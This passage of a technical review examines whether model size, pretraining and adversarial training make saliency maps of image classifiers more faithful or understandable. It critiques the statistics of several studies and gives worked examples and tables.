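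In May 2026, Cedro and Chlebus published a much larger version of the experiment. They trained 11 models (seven CNNs from scratch, two pretrained CNNs and two pretrained ViTs) on each of three datasets with three random seeds, for a total of 99 runs. After each run they drew 200 test images and computed maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation, which shuffles patches between images. This gave 600 scores per model for each method and dataset.

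The table shows the average RRA of the plain gradient for the smallest and largest model in each family. The top row gives the score an uninformative map would get.

| Model | COVID-19 X-rays | Pet photographs | Collapsed-lung X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.283 | 0.337 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.020 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.283 | 0.352 | 0.033 |
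| DenseNet-201 | 0.265 | 0.356 | 0.028 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.293 | 0.343 | 0.023 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.018 |

The second study did not find the decline that the 2024 study found in ResNets on COVID-19 images. The scores also differed more between the two studies than between model sizes. On X-rays from the same collection, ResNet-18 scored 0.199 in the 2024 study and 0.283 in the second. This gap of 0.084 is more than three times the gap between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 in the 2024 study. The two studies trained their networks differently and may have used different masks. The networks themselves may also have differed, since the studies list 6.1 and 11.2 million parameters for ResNet-18.

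The plain gradient scores high on the pet photographs mostly because the animals are large in the image, although Cedro and Chlebus describe this dataset as the one with the best localisation. One way to remove the effect of size is to divide the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, (RRA − m)/(1 − m), where m is the chance level. For ResNet-18, this gives 0.12 on the COVID-19 X-rays, 0.06 on the pet photographs and 0.01 on the collapsed-lung X-rays. The correction does not change the order of the models within a dataset, because the chance level is the same for all of them.

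Cedro and Chlebus tested the effect of size by comparing the models within each family: four ResNets, three DenseNets and two ViTs. With three families, three datasets, five saliency methods and two scores (RRA and DPP), they ran 90 rank-based tests and corrected for multiple comparisons. Scores differed significantly between model sizes in 42 tests. The largest model had the best score in 11 of these, and a smaller model matched or beat it in the other 31.

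Most of the statistically significant differences were negligible or small. For the CNNs, the choice of model accounted for at most 5% of the variation in scores. On the COVID-19 X-rays, ViT-B/16 had a significantly higher plain-gradient RRA than ViT-L/16, but the effect size (Cliff's δ = 0.08) means that a randomly chosen score from the smaller model would be higher than one from the larger model only about 54% of the time. The four ResNets also differed significantly in DPP, although their averages ranged only from 0.497 to 0.499. With 600 scores per model, a test can detect differences too small for users of the maps to notice.

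Cedro and Chlebus conclude that larger models do not reliably provide better explanations, and that nobody should choose a larger model on the assumption that it will. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the larger ViT-L/16 also took about nine times as long to train as ResNet-18.

### How often the largest model would win by luck

According to the paper's summary, the largest model came first in only 12% of comparisons. This figure overstates the evidence against large models. The largest of four ResNets would come first in only a quarter of tests if size made no difference, and the 12% is out of all tests, including the 48 without a significant result. A fairer benchmark is the number of significant tests that the largest model would win if every model in a family were equally likely to come first.

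| Family | Models | Significant tests | Wins expected by luck | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 4 | 19 | 4.8 | 4 |
| DenseNet | 3 | 13 | 4.3 | 3 |
| ViT | 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Total | | 42 | 14.1 | 11 |

The largest model won 11 times, against about 14 expected by chance. If the tests were independent, the total would typically vary by about 3, so a shortfall of this size would not be unusual. The real variation is probably larger, because Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP give similar maps and tend to produce the same winner. The largest model also tied for first place in several tests, which the table does not count as wins.

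The results therefore do not support a preference for either smaller or larger models. They show no consistent direction, but size could still have an effect, since effects in opposite directions could cancel in the total.

Two results did follow model size. The plain gradient had a slightly lower RRA on ViT-L/16 than on ViT-B/16 in all three datasets, and all three differences were significant. In the DenseNets, however, Grad-CAM's RRA on the COVID-19 X-rays rose with size, from 0.221 to 0.285 to 0.323. This was the largest effect in any of the CNN size tests, but in the other datasets DenseNet-201, the largest of the three DenseNets, had the lowest Grad-CAM score.

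### Weaknesses of the size tests

Cedro and Chlebus measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. On two of the three datasets, the COVID-19 X-rays and the pet photographs, every model except one pretrained DenseNet had an AUC of at least 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. There was more room for improvement on the collapsed-lung X-rays, but ResNet-101 did no better than ResNet-18 (both 0.86), and ViT-L/16 did worse than ViT-B/16 (0.80 against 0.83).

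The experiment therefore hardly tested the optimistic argument about model size. If the extra capacity did not improve the predictions, there is little reason to expect better maps. The training sets had only about 3,000 to 8,400 images, too few for a large network to benefit from its size. Hesse and colleagues found that faithfulness fell with depth and width on ImageNet, where accuracy did rise.

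The significance tests also treat the 600 scores for a model as independent, although they come from only three trained networks. Scores from the same network are related, because anything peculiar to its training run affects the scores of all 200 images. Drawing more images would reduce the uncertainty about those three networks, but not about what a fourth training run would give. Some images probably also appear more than once. The test set is a tenth of the collapsed-lung images with masks, or about 267 images, so the three samples of 200 must overlap unless the researchers drew a new test set for each seed.

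The strongest evidence for an effect of size in the CNNs, the Grad-CAM difference between DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, is borderline when each run is treated as one observation. The averages differ by 0.10, with standard deviations between runs of about 0.05 and 0.04. This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.20 and a p-value of about 0.05, before any correction for the other 89 tests, whereas the test on 600 scores per model gave p < 0.01.

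For the ViTs, the variation across the three runs understates the uncertainty, because the runs of each model repeated only the fine-tuning and started from the same pretrained weights. The comparison of ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 therefore rests on one pretrained model of each size, and differences in their pretraining other than model size could explain the result.

The 48 non-significant tests do not show that the models are equal, either. In one of them, the plain-gradient RRA of ResNet-101 on the COVID-19 X-rays was 0.003 higher than ResNet-18's. The variation between runs gives a confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to +0.02, which rules out a large difference. In another, DenseNet-201 scored 0.015 lower than DenseNet-121 for Grad-CAM on the pet photographs. The interval is about −0.09 to +0.06, so either model could be clearly better.

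Cedro and Chlebus report the statistical power of each test, meaning its chance of detecting an effect. They estimated power from the effects they observed, so a test with a high p-value nearly always has low estimated power. These estimates add little to the p-values and cannot be used to distinguish a real absence of difference from a noisy measurement.

Their test for the CNN families also ignores the order of the sizes, so it gives the same result whether the scores rise steadily from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 or the two middle models do best. On the COVID-19 X-rays, for example, the order by RRA for Integrated Gradients was ResNet-34, ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and ResNet-50. The difference between models was significant, but there was no trend with size. A test for a trend would address the question more directly.

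### The effect of pretraining

Pretraining changed the scores about as often as size did. Cedro and Chlebus compared ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 trained from scratch with versions pretrained on ImageNet and on 224,316 chest X-rays, respectively. Of 60 tests, 30 were significant. The pretrained model was better in 15 of them, and the model trained from scratch matched or beat it in the other 15.

The even split hides a difference between the two networks.

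| Pretrained model | Significant tests | Pretrained better | From scratch better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all datasets | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| DenseNet-121, COVID-19 and pets | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The middle row is weak evidence, because the pretrained DenseNet did not meet the researchers' convergence criterion in any run on those two datasets. On the pet photographs, its AUC was only 0.85.

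ImageNet pretraining usually raised ResNet-50's RRA. The gain was clearest on the pet photographs, which resemble ImageNet's images. Grad-CAM's RRA on these rose from 0.373 to 0.458. On the COVID-19 X-rays, Grad-CAM's RRA rose from 0.229 to 0.266, but the plain gradient's fell from 0.288 to 0.247.

The DenseNet result on collapsed lungs is more surprising, because the pretraining images were also chest X-rays. Both versions had an AUC of 0.86, but the plain gradient scored 0.033 on the network trained from scratch and 0.014, the chance level, on the pretrained one. Pretraining on similar images therefore does not guarantee better localisation. The low score may not be a fault in the map, since the pretrained network may use signs outside the marked area.

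The models in these comparisons differ in more than their starting weights. The pretrained models were trained in two stages, the second with a learning rate one hundredth of the other models' initial rate. This weakens the claim that pretraining itself caused the difference, but it hardly matters to someone choosing between two available models, who can't choose the training procedure separately.

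### Weight randomisation at different sizes

Cedro and Chlebus also compared the models by randomising the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and computing new maps for 32 pet photographs per seed. The table shows one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so a higher value means the map changed more. The ResNet-50s in the last two columns differ only in their training.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained |
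|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.788 | 0.890 | 0.832 | 0.785 | 0.848 | 0.998 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.688 | 0.803 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.713 | 0.994 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.773 | 0.888 | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.996 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.619 | 0.575 | 0.693 | 0.571 | 0.593 | 0.904 |

Among the ResNets, the deeper model's maps changed more for every method except Grad-CAM. DenseNet-201's maps also changed more than DenseNet-121's, though only slightly for the plain gradient (0.740 and 0.729). The researchers take a larger change as a sign that the map depends more on learned weights.

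But ten layers are more than half of ResNet-18 and only about a tenth of ResNet-101, so the test disturbs the smaller network much more. The gradient maps of ResNet-101 still changed more, which is more striking given that it kept most of its weights. This does not show that its maps are better. If the gradients of a deeper network are noisier, a smaller disturbance is enough to make the new map unrelated to the old one.

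The larger ViT's maps mostly changed less when ten layers were randomised. ViT-L/16 has 24 transformer blocks and ViT-B/16 has 12, so ten layers make up about half as large a share of ViT-L/16 as of ViT-B/16. This alone could explain the difference. Randomising the same proportion of each network, or all of it, would avoid the problem.

The comparison of the two ResNet-50s does not have this flaw, because they have the same number of layers. With pretraining, every map changed more when the weights were replaced with random ones, and the correlation between the plain gradient maps before and after replacement fell from about 0.15 to 0.002. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining strengthens the link between a map and the learned weights. The network trained from scratch on about 5,000 photographs may also have stayed closer to its random starting weights, so that new random weights changed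 it less. Either way, the result measures how much a map depends on the weights, and the localisation scores show that this dependence can increase without the map becoming more accurate.

Shuffling the input's pixels changed the Grad-CAM maps of both ViTs by 0.000, compared with 0.101 for ResNet-101. The ViT result is suspicious and may be due to the layer from which the software took the map, which the paper lists as "layernorm_after" in the last block. In a widely used implementation of the ViT, this layer comes after the last attention step, where the gradient for every patch token is zero.

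The localisation scores fit this explanation. On the ViTs, Grad-CAM's RRA was barely above chance, at 0.195 and 0.203 on the COVID-19 X-rays and 0.313 and 0.315 on the pet photographs. The maps cannot have been completely blank, because a blank map would have a DPP of 0, but they contained little information about location. If the layer was wrong, six of the 90 size tests, including one of the largest model's 11 wins, compare maps that contain no information about either model.

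### Whether people understand single units

Researchers have also studied whether larger models have internal units that are easier for people to understand. A unit here is a single feature map in a CNN or a single neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers, and understanding it means knowing what kind of image activates it. How understandable individual units are is separate from the reliability of a saliency map, which depends on how all the units combine to produce one prediction.

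*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine models. The smallest was GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014 with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN with 89 million. The others included ResNet-50, a wider version of it, DenseNet-201 and ViT-B. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled photographs.

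In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers tested 767 units, with 30 participants for each unit, and kept 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks.

When the examples were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not significant, and the ViT and ConvNeXt scored below GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet varied far more, from about 60% to 85%, and did not predict how well people understood the units. For the models tested with synthetic images designed to activate a unit, participants did worse than with photographs.

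The 80% also depended on an easy task, because the two new images were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When the researchers chose less extreme images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation, performance dropped sharply on both models they tested. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance.

Before the main experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice and chose the number of units accordingly. Their finding of no practically relevant difference is therefore more informative than a list of non-significant tests. However, the nine models differ in architecture, training and date as well as size, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of size.

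*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human results. The project's results page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the score reproduces the ranking of the nine models. But because the score matches the human results, any flaw in the task used to obtain them also affects the score.

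In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reported such a flaw. They repeated the task but replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which contain little information about it. Participants should then have been guessing, with an accuracy of about 50%, but they were right 60.0% of the time on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a ViT-B/32, probably because the least activating images let them rule out one of the two options.

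The baseline score, which people reach without understanding the unit, therefore differs between models. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and the ViT about 26, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and the ViT 46. Dividing each model's gain by its maximum gives 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for the ViT, which is practically a tie.

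Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's activity into features that each tend to represent one thing. In their new task, participants saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it in a new image, instead of choosing between two options. A score of 50 corresponds to chance. Participants also described features in words. The analysis covered six ViTs and 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

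Two of the six models were ordinary classifiers of different sizes. The larger, ViT-B, scored 86 for clicks, and the smaller, ViT-S, scored 80.3. Participants also agreed more about ViT-B's features, though their descriptions fitted the images about equally well for both models. These results favour the larger model, but they come from only one pair. Training made at least as much difference as size. Four models of about the same size as ViT-B, trained for general use on large image collections, scored between 71 and 79.7.

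### A fairer comparison of sizes

A fair test would start with a task on which larger models predict better, since the optimistic argument applies only to such tasks. It would use one family of models and change only depth or only width. Every size should have the same training data and stopping rule, but its own tuned learning rate, because a shared rate can suit one size and harm another. In the 2026 study by Cedro and Chlebus, the ResNet-50 trained from scratch had an average AUC of 0.77 on the collapsed-lung X-rays, while ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 both reached 0.86. The ResNet-50's lower score looks more like failed training than an effect of size.

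The researchers would then train each model size several times from different random starts, repeating any pretraining as well. They would score the maps on the same images for every model and correct each score for the size of the image's marked region. Using only images that all the models classify correctly would prevent differences in accuracy from changing the mix of images. A faithfulness test on the same models would help show whether a change in localisation comes from the map or from the model.

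Each training run would count as one observation. In an invented example to illustrate this, a researcher trains a small and a large model three times each and scores 200 images per run, with scores corrected so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect map.

| Invented scores | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Large model | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

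If the scores of single images have a standard deviation of 0.15, a test on 600 images per model gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.01 to 0.05, so the larger model appears significantly better. Using the three runs as the sample instead of the images gives an interval of about −0.05 to +0.11. The researcher cannot tell which model is better, because runs of the same model differ by more than the two models' averages do.

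To show that models of two sizes produce equally good maps, the researcher must choose an equivalence margin before the experiment, which is the largest difference that is too small to matter. The margin should depend on how people will use the maps. In the user experiment by Kares and colleagues, an increase of 0.1 in the localisation score of gradient-based maps was associated with only slightly better estimates of the network's accuracy. This suggests a margin of at least a few hundredths, although their score differs from a corrected RRA.

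Suppose the margin is 0.05, and the researcher trains 12 models of each size. The invented averages are now 0.14 for the small model and 0.15 for the large one, with a standard deviation of 0.035 between runs. The usual test for equivalence checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. Here the interval runs from about −0.015 to +0.035, within ±0.05, so the two sizes are equivalent for this purpose. With a margin of 0.02, the same results would be inconclusive. With three runs of each size and the same averages and spread, the interval would be about −0.05 to +0.07, too wide to establish equivalence even with the 0.05 margin.

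## Adversarial training and its effect on the maps

A developer who wants better saliency maps can change a model's training instead of its size. In adversarial training, an algorithm makes a small change to each training image, chosen to raise the model's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) as much as possible. The model then learns from the altered image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use this objective:

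min over θ of the average over training images of [max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)], with δ inside a budget ε

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, δ for the change to the image x, and L for the loss. The most common budget, called L∞, lets each pixel change by at most ε. An L2 budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so developers approximate it with a loop called projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ budget, it works as follows:

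1. Start from a random δ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of x + δ.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Cut back any change larger than ε and any pixel value outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights using the final image.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Bhusal and colleagues report using 40 steps of 0.01 and a maximum change of 0.1 per pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If a pixel starts at 0.50 with no random change and its gradient stays positive, it reaches 0.60 after ten steps and remains there. The 40 steps add 40 forward and backward passes to every weight update, so training takes about 41 times as much computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a version that requires less computation because it takes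 a single step.

### Gradients that look meaningful to people

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed features that people notice, such as edges. Other researchers later called these "perceptually aligned gradients". Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments as exploratory. A map that follows edges is also weak evidence of reliability, because an edge detector produces one without using a model.

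They suggest that the maps improve because people ignore such tiny changes to an image, so a model that also ignores them should depend on features closer to those people use. Their theoretical example shows how this can happen. One feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are almost pure noise, each shifted by 0.03 towards the label. Averaging these weak features predicts the label 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training favours them. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 reverses all the shifts, and the average's accuracy falls to 0.1%. Adversarial training therefore favours the single strong feature, which is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

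In this example, the ordinary model's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 features, while the robust model's gradient falls on one. Each map is correct for its own model, so a speckled map can be accurate when a model uses thousands of weak cues. The cleaner map cannot be used to explain the original model because it describes a different one, which is also less accurate on normal images.

### Why the gradients change

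Part of the effect follows from the shape of the budget. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, start from the fact that a small change δ raises the loss by about the sum of δᵢ × ∂L/∂xᵢ. With an L∞ budget, the attacker does best by changing every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, which gives

largest rise in loss ≈ ε × Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

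If the gradient is (3, −1, 0) and ε is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0) = 0.4. Adversarial training therefore acts approximately like ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This penalty shrinks small and large entries at the same rate, so many pixels end up with a gradient near zero and the map becomes sparser. The approximation holds only for small ε.

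The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, not of a logit. With softmax, adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so adversarial training does nothing to remove that function's gradient from a logit's map.

A second explanation is that adversarial training changes the direction of the gradient. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, which researchers call the image manifold. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) measured the distance from altered images to this manifold, using a generative network that compresses an image and rebuilds a typical-looking version of it. Images altered to fool adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those altered to fool ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training tilts the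 boundary between classes along directions in which the images hardly vary, so the gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary, points away from natural images, and that adversarial training removes this tilt. They confirmed this on a two-dimensional toy dataset.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the idea precise. At any image, the gradient splits into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Adding small random noise u changes the output f by about u·∇f, so the average squared change is σ² × ‖∇f‖², where σ is the noise level. If the noise is purely perpendicular to the manifold, only the perpendicular part of the gradient counts. Dividing one by the other gives

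change from off-manifold noise / change from all noise = ‖perpendicular part of the gradient‖² / ‖whole gradient‖²

A model ignores off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient lies along the manifold. If the gradient's component along the manifold has length 3 and its perpendicular component has length 4, the perpendicular component makes up 16/25 = 0.64 of the squared length. If adversarial training shrinks the perpendicular component from 4 to 1, that share falls to 1/10 = 0.1.

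Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training mainly shrinks the off-manifold part of the gradient, because the model can lose sensitivity to unnatural changes without doing worse on the training images, but it needs the on-manifold part to tell the classes apart. They do not prove that training behaves this way, but their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

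Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradients looked most natural at an intermediate strength of adversarial training. They compared the gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more typical. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked and then declined. However, a gradient can look natural without showing what the classifier uses.

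The theory also predicts that an ideal classifier's gradient falls only on the parts of the image that carry information about the label. If the background is unrelated to the label, the gradient falls only on the object. In the COVID-19 X-rays, the laterality markers also carried information about the label, so even an ideal classifier for that dataset could have gradients on them. Adversarial training does not protect a model against a shortcut that is large and bright enough to survive small changes to the pixels.

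### Evidence on faithfulness

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, tested whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. Their score, DiffROAR, extends the remove-and-retrain test. They keep only the top k% of pixels in every image and train a new network, then do the same with the bottom k%:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

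If the new networks reach 60% and 70% accuracy, DiffROAR is −10 points, which means the map has ranked the less useful pixels higher. A random map scores 0 on average.

Ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores whenever k was below 40%. Adversarially trained ResNets had positive scores, which rose with the budget. Results for simpler fully connected networks were more mixed. On photographs of house numbers, even the ordinary network scored above zero, and at k = 10% the adversarially trained ones scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher.

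As in other retraining tests, the new network can learn from the shape of the deleted area. A robust model's gradients tend to follow the object's outline, so the pattern of retained pixels could itself reveal the class. This would raise the robust models' DiffROAR even if the original network did not use the outline.

Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. Both ordinary and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the meaningless block left almost every prediction unchanged. In the example maps, ordinary networks still had large gradients on both blocks, while robust networks had them only on the digit.

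When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the ordinary networks' maps highlighted only the digit. They conclude that gradients "leak", meaning that a map for one image also marks places where evidence appears in other images. They prove that this can happen in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, whose gradient can be equally large at every position where evidence might appear.

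A simpler case shows the mechanism. Suppose the evidence is a +1 or −1 at one of five positions, the other four are 0, and the logit is the sum of all five. The gradient is 1 at every position, so the map correctly shows that changing any of the five values would change the logit, but it does not show where the evidence is in this image. If the evidence is +1, an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.35 can lower the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and reverse the prediction. A network that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 is safe, because the attacker can only reduce the 1 to 0.65. Its gradient is zero at the four empty positions, so its map marks only the position with the evidence. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind with the same attack limit, and the robust network's gradients singled out the correct position.

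Kim, Seo and Jeon also found that retraining scores on CIFAR-10 improved as the attacks used in training became stronger. The exception was the plain gradient of networks trained with an L2 budget, in the test that kept the highest-scored pixels instead of removing them. Accuracy on normal images fell almost steadily as the retraining scores rose.

### The curvature bound

Bhusal and colleagues studied stability as well as faithfulness. Their bound on the change in a map, for the one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x) with a smooth H, takes four steps to derive:

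1. By the chain rule, the gradient map at x is H′(s) × w, where s = w·x. At a nearby image x′ it is H′(s′) × w.
2. The distance between the two maps is therefore |H′(s′) − H′(s)| × ‖w‖.
3. By the mean value theorem, H′(s′) − H′(s) equals H″(ξ) × (s′ − s) for some ξ between s and s′.
4. Since s′ − s = w·(x′ − x), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |s′ − s| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x′ − x‖.

Combining these gives

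distance between maps ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

For example, let w be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let H be softplus, log(1 + eˢ), a smoothed version of the ReLU. The largest value of its second derivative is 0.25. The maps for two images 0.01 apart can differ by at most 0.25 × 25 × 0.01 = 0.0625, which is small compared with the gradient's maximum length of 5.

The bound fails for a ReLU because step 3 uses the mean value theorem, which requires H′ to be differentiable between s and s′. A ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. Putting zero into the formula would imply that the map never changes, but the gradient jumps from 0 to w when s crosses zero. Using a sharper softplus to approximate a ReLU does not help. If it is 100 times as sharp, the bound in the example becomes 6.25, which is more than the largest possible difference between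 the two maps.

The bound therefore guarantees nothing for standard ResNets, which use ReLUs. Adversarial training also doesn't appear in the bound. It penalises the size of the loss gradient and affects curvature only indirectly. Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar bound for Integrated Gradients, with an extra term for the slope of H and a curvature term that grows with the distance from the baseline.

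### Sparser maps and less accurate models

Their experiments compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. They used a small CNN for Fashion-MNIST, a wide 28-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They scored the maps on 1,000 images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly, so differences in accuracy did not change the mix of images. The table gives results for the plain gradient. Lower is better for Relative Output Stability (ROS), and higher is better for the deletion test ROAD.

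| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Sparsity (Gini) | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
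| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, with smoothing | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the sparsity of the saliency maps from 0.49, about the level of random noise, to 0.68. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. But ROS worsened from 2.33 to 2.55, and accuracy on normal images fell from 90.9% to 80.5%, roughly doubling the number of errors.

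ROS may have worsened without the maps becoming less stable, because it divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is designed to reduce. For example, if the map changes half as much as before but the logits change only a third as much, ROS rises by 50% even though the map is more stable. This could explain why the two kinds of stability moved in opposite directions.

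The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Bhusal and colleagues say that adversarially trained models typically have higher ROAD scores, but the plain gradient's score rose on only one of the three datasets. For Integrated Gradients, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. Without a random deletion order for each network as a baseline, a higher score could also mean that the adversarially trained network is more sensitive to missing pixels.

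The ImageNette results are the least reliable. The reported attack uses steps of 2/255 within a budget of 1/255, so a single step is as large as a pixel's whole allowed range. After the first step, every pixel with a nonzero gradient is at one end of that range, and the remaining 19 steps can only flip pixels between the two ends, not refine the attack. The network also gained little from this training, as it classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly and its accuracy on normal images fell by 25.5 points.

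The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. Bhusal and colleagues placed it after the first block of layers to suppress fine fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient. Adding it to adversarial training improved ROS on all three datasets, but ROS remained worse than with ordinary training in every case, for both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient's ROS improved only from 2.55 to 2.54.

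Differences between training runs could account for some of these changes. Under the published formula, the Gaussian filter has such a large width that the nine weights in its 3-by-3 window differ by less than 5%, which makes it practically the same as the mean filter that Bhusal and colleagues also tested. Yet on ImageNette the plain gradient's ROS was 2.77 with the Gaussian filter and 2.52 with the mean filter, a larger gap than the 0.14 between ordinary and adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the two filters differed by 0.05, five times the improvement from smoothing. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training changed the plain gradient's ROS by several times the gap between the filters, so its effect there is harder to attribute to differences between runs.

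### Ratings of trust

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three versions for 20 images, ten from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. They scored each map from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it.

| Training | Enough information to understand the decision | Trust in the classification | Chosen as most comprehensible |
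|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants described the ordinary maps as too noisy and those from adversarially trained models as sharper but incomplete. Smoothing made the maps easier to understand but hardly changed participants' trust.

Participants rated how much they trusted the classification. They were not asked to judge whether the map was right or to use the maps to predict anything. Higher trust is useful only if it is warranted, and on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained network made about twice as many errors as the ordinary one, so maps that increase trust in it could make users less careful. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, trust also did not indicate which maps helped people judge a network.

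### Stronger training and other penalties

Gong and colleagues varied the strength of the training and the type of penalty. Besides the L∞ budget, which penalises the sum of the gradient's magnitudes, they tested a group penalty that favours gradients of zero across whole patches. A third penalty, the elastic net, combines the magnitudes with their squares to make the pattern of zeros more stable. The table shows some of their results for an EfficientNet, a type of CNN, on ImageNette. Each DiffROAR score is an average over nine values of k and three initialisations.

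| Training | DiffROAR (points) | Sparsity (Gini) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.81 | 0.465 | 89.0 |
| L∞ budget, 0.01 | 2.95 | 0.567 | 90.5 |
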